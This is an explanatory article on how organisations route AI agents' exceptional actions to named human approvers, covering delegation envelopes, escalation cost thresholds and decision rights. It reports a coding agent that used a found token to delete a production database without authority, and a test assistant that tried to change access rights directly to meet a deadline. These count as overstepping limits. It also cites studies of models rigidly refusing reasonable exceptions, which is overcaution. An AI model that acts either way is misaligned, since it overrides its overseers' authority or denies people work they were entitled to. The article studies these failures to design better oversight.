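# How a named person authorises exceptional actions by AI agents

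## Agents, rules and exceptions

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions through tools such as databases, payment systems or command lines. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and automate office work, and some let them change records or make payments. An organisation gives its agent a standing delegation, which is advance permission to take a class of actions within stated limits. An exceptional action is one that the standing delegation forbids, does not cover, or leaves for a person to decide.

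Before an agent takes such an action, somebody has to decide whether to allow it. That person needs the authority to decide, the facts of the case and enough time to weigh them. Organisations already arrange this for human staff through duty rotas, spending limits and sign-off rules. Agents make it harder because they work at all hours, act within seconds and may hold credentials that give access to far more than their task requires.

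### Why the rules run out

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes the parts that most current agents share. A language model does the planning, written instructions define the agent's role and limits, a memory holds earlier information, and tools connect the model to other systems. The system also includes controls, such as access restrictions and requirements for human approval, and a log of what the agent did. The model produces a step, calls a tool, reads the result and produces the next step.

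An ordinary program follows steps that its programmer fixed. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that a person who uses an agent usually states only a goal, and the agent selects the operations as it gathers information. In their example, a user asks an assistant for a report drawn from approved records. The assistant can process the records on the company's own machines or send them to a hosted service, which discloses them to an outside party. The user gets the same report either way, but permission to read the records does not include permission to send them out. Whoever writes the agent's rules must do so before anyone knows which path it will take.

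Economists met this problem long ago in contracts. A complete contract would state what each party must do in every possible state of the world, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, collect the reasons why nobody can write one. The parties fail to think of some circumstances, and anticipating circumstances and drafting terms for them costs money. Some facts can't be verified afterwards, and others can't be described without ambiguity. Even a contract that looks finished has gaps. For example, an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop. The paper is about the reward functions that designers use to train AI systems, not a deployed agent's operating rules, but most of the limits it lists are on the person doing the writing, so they apply equally to an operations manual. *Societal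 Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) repeats the conclusion for AI systems in general, but acknowledges that researchers have explored little of what it means for language models.

A longer rulebook would narrow the gap and is worth writing for common cases. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also describe contracts that the parties deliberately leave incomplete because they expect a third party to fill the gap later with better information. A rule that sends a certain decision to a person works the same way. Some exceptions are therefore a deliberate part of a sound design.

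Human employees deal with gaps in the rules partly by asking. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci and Lu observe that older governance arrangements assumed a delegate who could interpret an ambiguity, seek clarification or decline to act. They hold that automated systems do not replicate this judgement. That claim is too sweeping for agents built on language models, which can stop and ask but do not always do so.

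### Permission and authority

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe a startup’s database* reports the founder's account that the agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it found a mismatched credential and tried to fix it. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, the cloud company that hosted the data. The agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to send Railway a deletion command. The token was valid for everything in the customer's account, so Railway's system ran the command immediately, and at the time users could not undo a deletion sent this way. Railway later recovered the data and put a 48-hour delay on such deletions.

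Both companies had reason to place the blame elsewhere, and press accounts differ on whether PocketOS had given the agent its access or the agent had found it. The founder and the host agree that nobody had told the agent to delete the database. The agent had permission, in that the technical system let it act, but it lacked authority, because nobody entitled to give it the right to act had done so.

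Someone can also have the authority to do something that the system doesn't permit. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product manager Vivek Vuppala describes an invented employee, Emily, who asks her company's assistant for access to a customer dashboard. The designated approver agrees, which gives her the right to see it, but a missing licence or an account restriction can still prevent her from opening it. The agent therefore has to check whether an approved action is possible.

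*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) expresses the distinction in terms of sets. *K* is the set of actions an agent can technically produce, given its model, tools and credentials, and *A* is the ceiling of authority that its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) has declared. The PocketOS deletion was inside *K* but outside *A*. Neither the actions in *K* nor the role a prompt assigns can enlarge *A*, so an agent does not gain an administrator's rights because its instructions call it a database administrator.

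Security engineers know one route into that region as the confused deputy problem. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes this as an outsider tricking an agent with valid credentials into misusing them. An agent can also enter that region without an outsider's involvement. Vuppala reports that his team was testing an assistant whose job was to file access requests. When a tester mentioned that the dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was tomorrow, the agent skipped the request within seconds and tried to change the access rights directly.

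Documents differ in how they use "authority" and "permission". IMDA, for example, gives "authority" as another name for the range of actions that an agent's tools and permissions allow, which is permission in the sense above. The distinction matters to people who work with agents. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which interviewed and surveyed software practitioners, concludes that a permission system should separate what the user actually requested from what the agent is permitted to do. Participants also cared whether they could reverse an action.

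### A shop at ten past two

In this invented example, an online shop's operations agent looks after the servers overnight. At 02:10 the agent finds that the order database will run out of disk space at 03:00. The hosting company cannot enlarge the disk before morning. The agent's credentials allow it to delete an old archive, which would free enough space. However, the shop's retention policy forbids the deletion, and nobody could restore the archive. The agent could instead stop the shop from taking new orders. The shop would lose its sales for the rest of the night, but staff could turn ordering back on with a single command. The agent's instructions do not mention stopping orders.

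Deleting the archive is a forbidden action because the retention policy prohibits it. Whoever approves the deletion must have the right to set that policy aside, and the right to run the database may not include this.

No rule permits or forbids stopping orders, so it is an uncovered action. Bucci and Lu hold that the default is refusal unless there is a positive finding of authority, and that a system which meets conditions outside its defined authority should suspend the action and escalate, meaning pass the decision to a person with the right to make it. A less strict view would treat the lack of a rule as permission, especially when the step is reversible and time is short. An agent that stops at every gap in its instructions will stop often, and at 02:10 stopping itself uses up time. But under the strict default nobody has to rely on the agent's own reading of what its employer would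 have wanted, which is what failed at PocketOS.

The remaining kind is the reserved action, which is named in a rule that requires a person to decide each time. Whoever wrote the rule foresaw the case and chose not to settle it in advance. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026), which proposes a method for deciding what an organisation should let an agent do, gives the example of a fictional bank whose assistant may read accounts and prepare payments but needs the client's approval for each payment. IMDA recommends such checkpoints for high-stakes actions, irreversible ones such as permanent deletion, and atypical ones such as a delivery route twice as long as the median.

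Real rules do not always fit neatly into these categories. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reproduces a text that the PocketOS agent generated when the company's engineers questioned it, including one of the agent's rules. The rule forbade destructive or irreversible git commands (git is a program that tracks versions of code) unless the user explicitly asked for them. The agent had deleted a storage volume through the hosting company's interface, which is not a git command. Read literally, the rule left this action uncovered, although its evident purpose included such deletions. Even the git commands were reserved rather than forbidden, since the user could ask for them. The agent's text called the deletion a violation of its rules, but a model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of what produced the action. On any of these readings, the agent should have stopped and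 asked.

### What an approval gives, and who answers for it

An organisation can let an agent act through a standing delegation or through a one-off authorisation, which approves one specified action and gives no right to repeat it. One-off authorisation corresponds to level 2 on the five-step scale of independence that Cuneo and colleagues propose, where the agent needs explicit human approval for each consequential action outside its own preparatory work. Standing delegation corresponds to level 3, where the agent carries out a defined class of such actions under an approved mandate, without asking each time, and escalates when it reaches the mandate's limits. One agent can work at both levels for different tasks, and an organisation may choose level 2 even when its systems would support level 3. Cuneo and colleagues have not yet tested the scale in practice, but the distinction between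 the two levels does not depend on such a test.

Problems arise when people treat a one-off authorisation as a standing one. Zhou and Zhang define an approval as a confirmation that permits a sensitive operation or expands the agent's grant. Suppose a manager at the shop, woken at 02:20, agrees to let the agent delete one archive. If the system stores this as an expanded grant, the agent may delete the next archive a month later without waking anyone. Under Vuppala's rule for Emily, her "yes" covers one request, not a role, and a different dashboard or a higher level of access needs a fresh confirmation. The delegation record, the document or credential that states who granted what authority to which agent, has to show whether the approver meant to permit one operation or expand the grant.

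Approving an action also differs from being accountable for its result. The approver decides whether the action goes ahead, and the accountable person or organisation has to answer for what follows, including for the arrangements that made the decision necessary. PwC Singapore, one of the firms whose practice IMDA describes, separates the two in a system that drafts research reports. Staff review and approve the drafts they use, while a "use case owner" remains accountable for the responsible use of the application and for making sure it has suitable human oversight. At the shop, a duty manager who approves stopping the orders answers for that choice, given the facts in front of her, but she does not take over responsibility from whoever let the disk fill up. IMDA holds that the organisations which deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do,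 so approving an action does not transfer all the responsibility to the approver.

### Why the approver needs a name

If the shop's instructions tell the agent to "ask management", and the agent writes to a mailbox that fifteen people can read, each of them may assume that someone else will deal with it. No one has failed in a duty by not responding.

Blair, Thompson and Wuensch (2005), in *Electronic Helping Behavior*, measured a mild version of this effect. They e-mailed 400 graduate students, apparently from a fellow student, asking for the web address of the university library. The header and text indicated that the message had gone to one, two, 15 or 50 people. Over two weeks, 36% of students who saw one or two recipients replied, compared with 14% of those who saw 15 or 50. The reply rate was no lower with two recipients than with one, or with 50 than with 15. Blair and colleagues also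 discuss Markey's earlier study of 400 chat rooms, in which help came more slowly when more people were present. The delay nearly disappeared when the request named one of them, but Markey did not assign the rooms at random and so could not show causation.

This evidence is limited because the students were deciding whether to do a stranger a favour, whereas an employee on call has a duty. Another e-mail study used the same four group sizes but asked people to fill in a survey. It found no difference between the groups, perhaps because people assume that a survey needs many respondents. Still, when a shared mailbox has no rota, answering a request at night is close to doing a favour. The figures suggest that adding one deputy, a person appointed in advance to decide when the approver cannot, need not dilute responsibility. But almost two thirds of the students on the short lists never replied,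 so naming someone is not enough without also giving them a duty to respond.

The shop needs a named approver, meaning an identifiable person who holds the decision right (the recognised right to approve or refuse this kind of action) when the request arrives. Naming "the duty manager" is enough if the rota shows who that is at 02:10. Otherwise, the agent or a colleague must first find out, which uses up some of the fifty minutes.

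When an agent recognises that an action lies outside its standing delegation, it stops and sends the named approver or the deputy a request that states the action, the facts and the deadline. The approver checks the request and approves or refuses it. The agent then does only what the approver authorised or, if no answer arrives in time, only what its instructions already allow. A record of the request, the decision and the result is kept for whoever reviews the case.

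## How an action is recognised as exceptional

Before an agent can send a request to the named approver, either ordinary software or the language model must mark the action as exceptional. The software can check each tool call against coded limits before the call runs, and the model can compare its next step with its written instructions. Coded limits apply the same way every time but cover only the cases that somebody anticipated. The model can consider other cases, though it can also misjudge them.

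### What triggers a request

Many triggers are fixed rules that name an operation. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, give examples: an agent may draft a message but not send it, hold a fare but not buy the ticket, or isolate a computer from the network but not delete its data. They define an action by its operation, object, content, actor, tool and time, because the same text can be acceptable in one action and forbidden in another. An e-mail offering a customer a refund commits the company to nothing while it is a draft, but a rule such as "may use e-mail" does not distinguish drafting from sending. The git rule at PocketOS had a similar fault, because it named one program when the danger was deletion by any means.

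Money limits are easy to code. In Armesto and Kolb's main example, an agent may rebook an employee's domestic flight in the same cabin if the new fare is at most $200 higher. A person decides if the increase is bigger, the trip is international or there is a visa risk. But the shop's agent could delete the archive without spending anything, so the shop also needs a trigger for actions that nobody can undo.

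OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, says models should prefer steps that are easy to reverse. In one example, the recommended reply to a user who wants old promotional e-mails deleted is an offer to archive them instead. Whether a step is reversible depends partly on the system around it. For example, Railway's deletion command became much less dangerous once the company added a 48-hour delay. Disclosure is harder to deal with, because restoring a backup doesn't remove an outsider's copy of a file. Someone who knows the systems should therefore classify the operations in advance instead of relying on the model's guess.

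The agent's uncertainty can also trigger a request for approval, though not every doubt needs an approver. Armesto and Kolb match the response to the kind of doubt. If the user's request is ambiguous, the agent should ask what it means. If a source is out of date, the agent should fetch a current one, and if the usual tool is unsuitable, it should find an approved alternative or try a simulation first. The agent should escalate only when it lacks authority, because more reasoning may improve a weak answer but can't replace a missing approval.

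All of these triggers can miss a total that builds up from small actions. If the shop lets its agent refund up to $100 at a time without asking, the agent can make 400 refunds of $100 in one night and pay out $40,000 without exceeding its limit. Armesto and Kolb therefore supplement the conditions on each step with a condition on the whole sequence of actions, which can cap a total or rule out a combination. For example, a company may let an employee draft payment instructions and approve payments, but not do both for the same payment.

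The shop could set a daily ceiling of $5,000, so that the fifty-first $100 refund goes to the approver. The payment system should keep the count, since several copies of the agent may be issuing refunds at once and none has the total. It should also count refunds per customer, because an agent could otherwise split a $1,000 refund into ten smaller ones that are each permitted.

### Delegation envelopes

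Armesto and Kolb combine these limits in what they call a delegation envelope, the set of actions that an agent may take without asking. It is a formal version of a standing delegation. An action *a* belongs to the envelope only if it meets four conditions:

- σ(*a*): the action fits what the user asked for.
- ε(*a*): the agent relied on information that the rules accept.
- π(*a*): the agent is using a permitted method.
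- ι(*a*): the agent has the authority to take the action.

Without the subscripts that mark time, the deterministic envelope is

*D* = { *a* : σ(*a*) ∧ ε(*a*) ∧ π(*a*) ∧ ι(*a*) }

where *a* ranges over the actions available to the agent and ∧ means "and". In words, *D* contains every available action that meets all four conditions. Suppose the travel agent finds a suitable flight for $150 more, but the price is 20 minutes old and the rules accept only prices less than 15 minutes old. The action fails on ε, and the agent can fix that by checking the price again. Deleting the shop's archive fails on ι, and no further checking by the agent will change that.

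An agent often can't be certain whether an action meets a condition, for instance when it has to interpret a policy written in ordinary English. The risk-sensitive envelope therefore uses a probability:

*D*<sub>α</sub> = { *a* : Pr[σ(*a*) ∧ ε(*a*) ∧ π(*a*) ∧ ι(*a*)] ≥ α(*R*(*a*)) }

Here *R*(*a*) is a score for how serious the action is, and α(*R*(*a*)) is the confidence required for an action that serious. The required confidence never falls as seriousness rises. The agent may act if the probability that all four conditions hold is at least the required confidence. Suppose a company requires 80% for holding a fare and 99% for buying a ticket. An agent that is 95% confident that all four conditions hold may then hold the fare but not buy the ticket. If each condition instead had a separate and independent 95% chance of being met, the joint probability would be about 81%, just above the 80%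 needed to hold the fare.

Applying this version to authority is risky because an agent that estimates its own authority may convince itself that it may exceed a limit, as Vuppala's test assistant apparently did when it tried to change access rights directly. Where a written rule settles the matter, software should check ι as a plain yes or no. Probabilities are better suited to questions of meaning and evidence.

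The agent acts without asking inside the envelope. It must ask at the edge, and outside it must escalate or not act. The travel agent may hold a fare and draft a notification. It asks about a fare increase close to the $200 cap, and it may not buy a ticket or change an international trip without approval. The formulas classify actions only as inside or outside, so the organisation has to define the edge. It might require the agent to ask about any increase between $180 and $200, because fares can rise between the check and the purchase.

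Armesto and Kolb also suggest rewording the rules without changing their meaning and checking whether the envelope still contains the same actions. If a paraphrase changes what the agent may do, the limits depend too much on wording. Armesto and Kolb have not tested any of this on a working system, and both are executives at a software company whose products they cite as illustrations. The envelope is therefore best treated as a clear way to write limits down, with unproven practical benefits.

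### When a question is worth its cost

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) compare two costs to work out how confident an agent should be before it acts without asking a person. Let *p* be the probability that the agent's decision is right, *W* the cost of a wrong action and *Q* the cost of asking. A correct action costs nothing.

If the agent acts, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *W*, the chance of error times the cost of the error. If it asks, the cost is *Q*, assuming that the reviewer is always right. The agent should therefore ask when

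(1 − *p*) × *W* > *Q*, or equivalently 1 − *p* > *Q* / *W*.

Suppose a question takes $20 worth of a manager's time. If an error would cost $5,000, *Q* / *W* is 20/5,000, so asking is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 0.4%. For a $50 error, the threshold is 40%. Real reviewers make mistakes, which reduces the value of asking.

The rule also needs an unbiased estimate of *p*. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a consistent bias in the estimate raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it further. In the example of the $5,000 error, an agent that puts its chance of being right at 99.6% is just confident enough to act without asking. If that estimate is two percentage points too high, the true chance of error is 2.4% and the expected loss is $120, six times the $20 cost of asking.

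*Q* should also include any money lost while the agent waits for an answer. If the shop would lose $300 during the wait, asking would cost $320 in all, and the threshold for a $5,000 error would rise from 0.4% to 6.4%. The estimated loss from an error should include any repeats of it. A single $100 refund justifies a $20 question only if the chance of error is above 20%. But if the agent has misread the refund policy, it may make the same mistake 400 times. One question about the policy could then prevent a loss of $40,000, and is worth asking if the chance of error is above 0.05%.

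The calculation does not determine who has the right to act. An agent that is 99.9% sure about deleting the archive still needs approval, because the retention policy forbids the deletion. The calculation is useful to whoever has the right to set the thresholds, and to an agent that is unsure about an action within its standing delegation.

### How language models decide whether to ask

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also measured how eight language models make this choice. They used four large datasets of recorded outcomes: whether hotel guests kept their bookings, whether a lender approved loans, whether readers labelled Wikipedia comments toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. Each model first predicted the outcome, then saw its prediction again and chose whether to implement it or escalate to a person.

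In most prompts, the researchers stated how reliable a prediction would be, for example that the lender had approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. They varied this figure over 250 scenarios per condition to see how each model responded to a known chance of error. They then fitted a line to the results to find the accuracy at which the model escalated half the time. A higher accuracy at this point means the model is more cautious.

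| Model | Accuracy at which it escalated half the time |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% |

A figure above 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if its prediction were certain to be right. Neither size nor developer predicted the result. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, for example, are 38 points apart. Whether a threshold is sensible depends on the costs. Qwen3.5-9B's 56% is close to the 60% that the rule gives for a $50 error and a $20 question, but for the $5,000 error the rule gives 99.6%. An organisation that replaces one model with another may therefore change how often its agent asks, even if the instructions stay the same.

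The researchers then removed the reliability figure and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. This self-estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. Averages could hide such errors. GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate was 80% and its actual accuracy was 78%, but in individual conditions the self-estimate ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

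Stating the penalties for errors and questions in the prompt helped, but sometimes only slightly without extended reasoning. When an error was penalised four times as heavily as a question, the agent should have escalated if its accuracy was below 75%. Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly 62.0% of the time with neither aid and 63.9% with the penalties stated. Extended reasoning alone left it at 61.9%, because the model predicted more accurately but escalated less. With both, it reached 78.8%. The same combination raised GPT-5-mini from 64.7% to 87.1%.

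Further training worked better still. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that took the accuracy from the prompt and calculated the expected cost. The trained model chose correctly at least 98.3% of the time on all four collections, including the film ratings, which the training had left out. When the prompt didn't give the accuracy, the model generated its own figure, usually between 75% and 85%. On the two collections the researchers tested this way, its score fell to about 84% overall, and to between 48% and 68% when an error cost four times as much as a question.

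So training can teach a model the arithmetic, but someone has to supply the error rate. A shop can measure how often its agent gets refunds wrong, but it will have few past cases, perhaps none, of stopping orders at 02:10. The tests also used yes-or-no predictions with known costs, and newer models may behave differently.

### Rigid refusal and unauthorised action

A model may also refuse something that most people would allow. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) gave people and models ten short scenarios, each with a rule and a reason to break it. Each scenario had six versions, which differed in how far the action would break the rule. The 303 participants, all in the United States, saw one randomly chosen version of each scenario. Thirteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta answered every version.

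In one scenario, a friend wants flour for a birthday cake and says not to pay more than $10. When the flour cost $10.01, 92.3% of people bought it, while the models almost always refused. In another, a shirt company accepts returns only in original condition, and a customer wants to return a shirt that arrived torn. 72.7% of people accepted the return, but the models usually turned it down.

People also considered how far a request went beyond the rule. Most (90.6%) refused a delivery 15 miles outside the permitted area, but 59.6% approved one 0.01 miles outside. The models mostly refused both. People refused significantly less often than OpenAI's models in all 60 versions, Anthropic's in 58, Meta's in 55 and Google's in 48.

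Asking the models to reason from an ethical theory made little difference, and step-by-step reasoning helped only slightly. Training on human answers helped more. Before training, GPT-4o's refusal rates differed from people's by 42.6 percentage points on average. Training on yes-or-no answers reduced the gap to 29.3 points, and training on just 50 answers with explanations reduced it to 15.9. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, yes-or-no answers worked slightly better than answers with explanations. Both models also moved closer to human judgement in scenarios outside their training.

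These results show that the models, which are now dated, applied rules more literally than most people do, but not that an agent should break a rule whenever most people would. The participants were members of the public with no responsibility for the policies they set aside. More importantly, the experiment required a yes or a no, whereas an agent at work can also ask the friend about the extra cent, or refer the torn shirt's return to someone who can waive the policy. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues accept that strict adherence may be better where exceptions have serious legal or wider consequences.

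A refusal does real harm when nobody considers the request further. The customer with the torn shirt loses her money if the agent rejects the return and tells nobody at the company. Escalating the request takes a few minutes of someone's time. Training an agent to copy the majority's answers would remove many bad refusals, but it would also teach the agent to exceed limits its employer had set.

The opposite failure is to act without authority, as the PocketOS agent did. Armesto and Kolb propose measuring both failures. The false-autonomy rate is the share of unauthorised actions that an agent carries out without escalating. The over-escalation rate is the share of tasks that it escalates even though they lie inside its envelope. An organisation needs both figures, because an agent that escalated everything would have a false-autonomy rate of zero but be useless.

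### Developers' instructions on scope

An organisation that deploys an agent writes its own limits, but the developer has already trained the model to treat limits in a certain way. OpenAI's Model Spec (27 October 2025) requires the assistant and the user to share a clear "scope of autonomy". The scope covers the goals the assistant may pursue, the side effects it may cause and when it must stop for approval. It must also include a time after which the assistant stops until someone confirms a new scope. In an example about booking a business trip, the assistant proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline, and asks the user to confirm them before it books anything.

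Once the user and the assistant have agreed the scope, the assistant must stay within it, even if going further seems likely to help the user. If it can't finish the task, or could do much better with a wider scope, it must tell the user and ask for approval. Users and the businesses that build on OpenAI's models can widen the scope, but they can't remove the requirement to stay within it. OpenAI warns against making the scope too narrow, since people who have to confirm trivial steps may start approving everything automatically. Within the scope, the assistant has more freedom. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that in agentic work the model should fill in missing details itself while controlling side effects.

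Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude models to be helpful while avoiding unsafe, unethical or deceptive actions. Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, because people writing rules often fail to anticipate a situation, but it accepts that clear rules make more sense where errors are severe enough for predictability to be critical. In one example about scope, a user asks Claude to fix a bug. Claude should point out other bugs it notices but need not fix them. It should interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and ask when they are genuinely ambiguous.

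The two approaches could lead to different results with the $10.01 flour. Under OpenAI's rule, an assistant with an agreed $10 limit has to ask before it pays the extra cent. Anthropic's emphasis on the most plausible reading of a request leaves more room to argue that the friend wouldn't mind. Anthropic's approach avoids a pointless question about the flour, but OpenAI's rule is safer for the shop's archive because it does not depend on the agent's view of what the owner would want. The difference shrinks when the deploying business writes explicit limits, since Anthropic also expects Claude to follow restrictive instructions that plausibly have a legitimate business reason.

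Both companies acknowledge that their models do not always follow these documents, so the shop should also enforce its most important limits outside the model. If the payment system blocks the fifty-first refund, the $5,000 ceiling holds even when the agent has misread its instructions.

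## Who has the right to decide

Once software or the model has marked an action as exceptional, the request has to go to someone who has the right to decide. The candidates are the user who set the task, the agent's owner, the owner of the affected system or data, and the risk or compliance function. In a small firm, one person may fill all four roles. In a larger firm, the people in these roles know different things and stand to lose different things if the action goes wrong.

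### The four candidates

The user should settle what an ambiguous instruction meant, because the user knows what the task was for. But assigning a task does not give the user authority over everything it affects. IMDA's rule of thumb is that users should not be able to give an agent wider permissions than they have themselves, and the same limit makes sense for approvals. An employee who may not delete a file should not be able to approve an agent's request to delete it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written by six national cyber agencies, describes what can happen without that limit: a malicious insider asks an agent that installs software updates to patch every device and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, even though the insider is not in the privileged IT group.

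The agent's owner is accountable for the agent itself. JPMorganChase's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, recommends that an identifiable person own each agentic system, its approved use and its controls. This owner can decide what the agent is for and switch it off. But the owner of a purchasing agent does not own the contracts that the agent edits. If the owner could approve every exception, their authority would extend to any department whose systems the agent could reach.

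The owner of the affected system or data usually has the best claim to decide, because that person knows who relies on it and has to deal with any damage. In Vuppala's dashboard example, the decision belonged to the dashboard's designated approver, not to Emily or whoever ran the assistant. However, a data owner who gains nothing from another team's request may refuse it even when it is reasonable.

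Risk and compliance staff know the rules that bind the whole organisation, but they are poorly placed to judge whether an action is worth taking because they don't run the part of the business that would benefit. If they approve individual actions, they may also have to review their own decisions later.

One of IMDA's case studies shows how a company can divide these decisions. Dayos, a business software company, scored each type of IT request by the harm an error would do, whether staff could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review it. For the 60% of requests with the lowest risk, the agent proposes a solution and the user confirms it. For another 30%, a qualified engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and the release of new software to live systems.

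The low-risk group includes requests for access. A user can confirm that the agent has understood which system she wants to see, but her confirmation doesn't show that she should see it. It is enough only if the system's owner has already agreed to that kind of access for people like her.

### One approval, two approvals or a veto

One approval is enough when the action affects one owner's property, breaks no rule that someone else set, and would cause a loss that the owner can bear or reverse. Stopping the shop's orders meets these conditions if the duty manager is responsible for overnight sales.

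Two approvals make sense when two people are responsible for different parts of the decision. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (Shariff, 2026) gives the example of a fictional consumer-goods company. A country manager may approve discounts of up to 10%, and a regional director must approve anything higher. Above 25%, the finance department must also approve. The director can judge whether the customer is worth the discount, and finance can judge whether the company can afford it.

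An organisation may also want two people to check the same facts, in case one is careless or dishonest. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of bad requests. If their errors are independent, both will miss only 4%. But if the second reviewer trusts the first instead of checking, the figure stays at 20%. Requiring two approvals also blocks more good requests. If each reviewer independently refuses 5% of good requests, together they will block 9.75%. JPMorganChase lists dual authorisation as one option among several, alongside single approval and outright prohibition, and recommends that firms choose according to the action's consequences and whether they can reverse it.

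A veto is the right to stop an action without the right to authorise it. If the veto holder does not object in time, the action goes ahead, whereas an action that needs a second approval stays blocked until the second approver agrees. A veto suits a compliance team that expects to object rarely, because the team need only respond to the cases that worry it. It does not suit an irreversible action, because a late objection cannot undo the action. For such an action, compliance should either have to approve it or stay out of the decision.

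Suppose that the shop's archive contains old order records, that the finance director set the retention policy, and that a compliance officer checks the shop's legal duties. The decision rights might then look like this:

| Person | Deleting the archive | Stopping new orders |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's owner | Can check the agent's facts or suspend it | Can check the agent's facts or suspend it |
| Duty manager, who runs the order database | Can ask for the deletion but not approve it | Approves alone |
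| Finance director | Must approve the exception to the policy | Has no part in the decision |
| Compliance officer | Must also approve, because nobody could restore the archive | Can object, but silence does not delay the action |

The duty manager set the agent's overnight task, so she is also the user. She has a strong reason to save the database and little reason to care about old records, so she should not decide whether to delete the archive. The compliance officer may find that tax law or a contract requires the shop to keep the records. If so, nobody at the shop can authorise the deletion, because a company cannot excuse itself from a duty it owes to others. Even without such a duty, the agent would need answers from two people before 03:00. Stopping the orders needs only one person's answer and does less lasting harm, so the agent should request that first.

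### Passing unusual problems upward

Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) explains why organisations send rare problems to a few specialists. In his model, learning to solve a problem takes time and money, so it is worth teaching every worker to solve the common problems but not the rare ones. A worker who can't solve a problem passes it to a specialist, who spends time on it whether or not she knows the answer. If she doesn't, she passes it up again. Each higher layer receives only the problems that the layers below could not solve, so it needs fewer people than the layer below it.

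A simple version of the model shows how much work one approver can support. Let *s* be the share of cases that the front line handles without help, *h* the minutes that the approver spends on each question, and *T* the minutes she has available. The number of cases she can support is

*T* / (*h* × (1 − *s*))

Suppose an agent handles 98% of its cases under its standing delegation, and each remaining case takes six minutes of a manager's time. In an eight-hour shift, the manager can decide 80 of these, which is enough to support 4,000 cases in total. If the agent handles only 90% of cases itself, she can support only 800. Raising the share from 98% to 99% would double her capacity to 8,000, as would cutting her time per decision to three minutes. Clear rules for common cases can therefore increase her capacity more than pressure to answer quickly.

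The archive does not fit Garicano's assumptions that everyone wants the same result and that whoever knows the answer may act on it. A database engineer may know best how to free disk space but have no right to waive the retention policy. The finance director has that right but may not be the duty manager's superior. The request may therefore have to go across the hierarchy rather than up it, to the person with the right to decide, who can then consult an expert.

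In March 2026, The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported that junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon now needed a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes, citing an internal e-mail obtained by the Financial Times. That month, Fortune (2026) described the rule as one that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, reportedly planned to introduce at a weekly meeting.

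Amazon replied that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false. It said that only one of the recent outages on its shopping site involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Another Fortune article (2026) cites the Financial Times's finding that a document for the meeting originally named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that someone removed the reference beforehand.

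A manager may have proposed a rule that the company never adopted, which would explain both accounts. The public evidence does not establish that the rule took effect. Amazon does acknowledge a narrower change, which made peer review mandatory for access to live systems after a separate incident at its cloud business in December 2025. A peer provides a second check, but a senior engineer is more likely to recognise outdated advice. Amazon also blames its systems for letting one user's error spread too far. A technical limit on the damage would help whoever gives the approval.

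### Formal and real authority

A person can have the right to decide without controlling the decision. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole define formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over the decision. In their model, a boss and a subordinate each try to learn which of several projects is good. If the boss is informed, she chooses. If only the subordinate is informed, the boss accepts his proposal, because choosing blindly could be disastrous and doing nothing would gain her nothing. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead.

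Let *E* be the chance that the boss is informed and *e* the chance that the subordinate is. If the two are independent, the subordinate has real authority with probability

(1 − *E*) × *e*

Suppose a human approver takes the boss's place and an AI agent the subordinate's, and the approver is informed 10% of the time and the agent 90%. The approver makes an informed choice in 10% of cases. In 81% (0.9 × 0.9), she is uninformed and follows the informed agent. In the remaining 9% (0.9 × 0.1), neither is informed and the action does not go ahead. The company would have a record of human approval for every action taken, though the agent had effectively decided 81% of all cases. The agent's share would fall below half only if the approver were informed more than 44% of the time.

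Whether this matters depends on how closely the agent's choices match what the approver would want. Let *B* be the value to the approver of her own best choice, and α the fraction of that value she gets from the agent's choice. Before the cost of gathering information, her expected benefit is

*B* × [*E* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × α]

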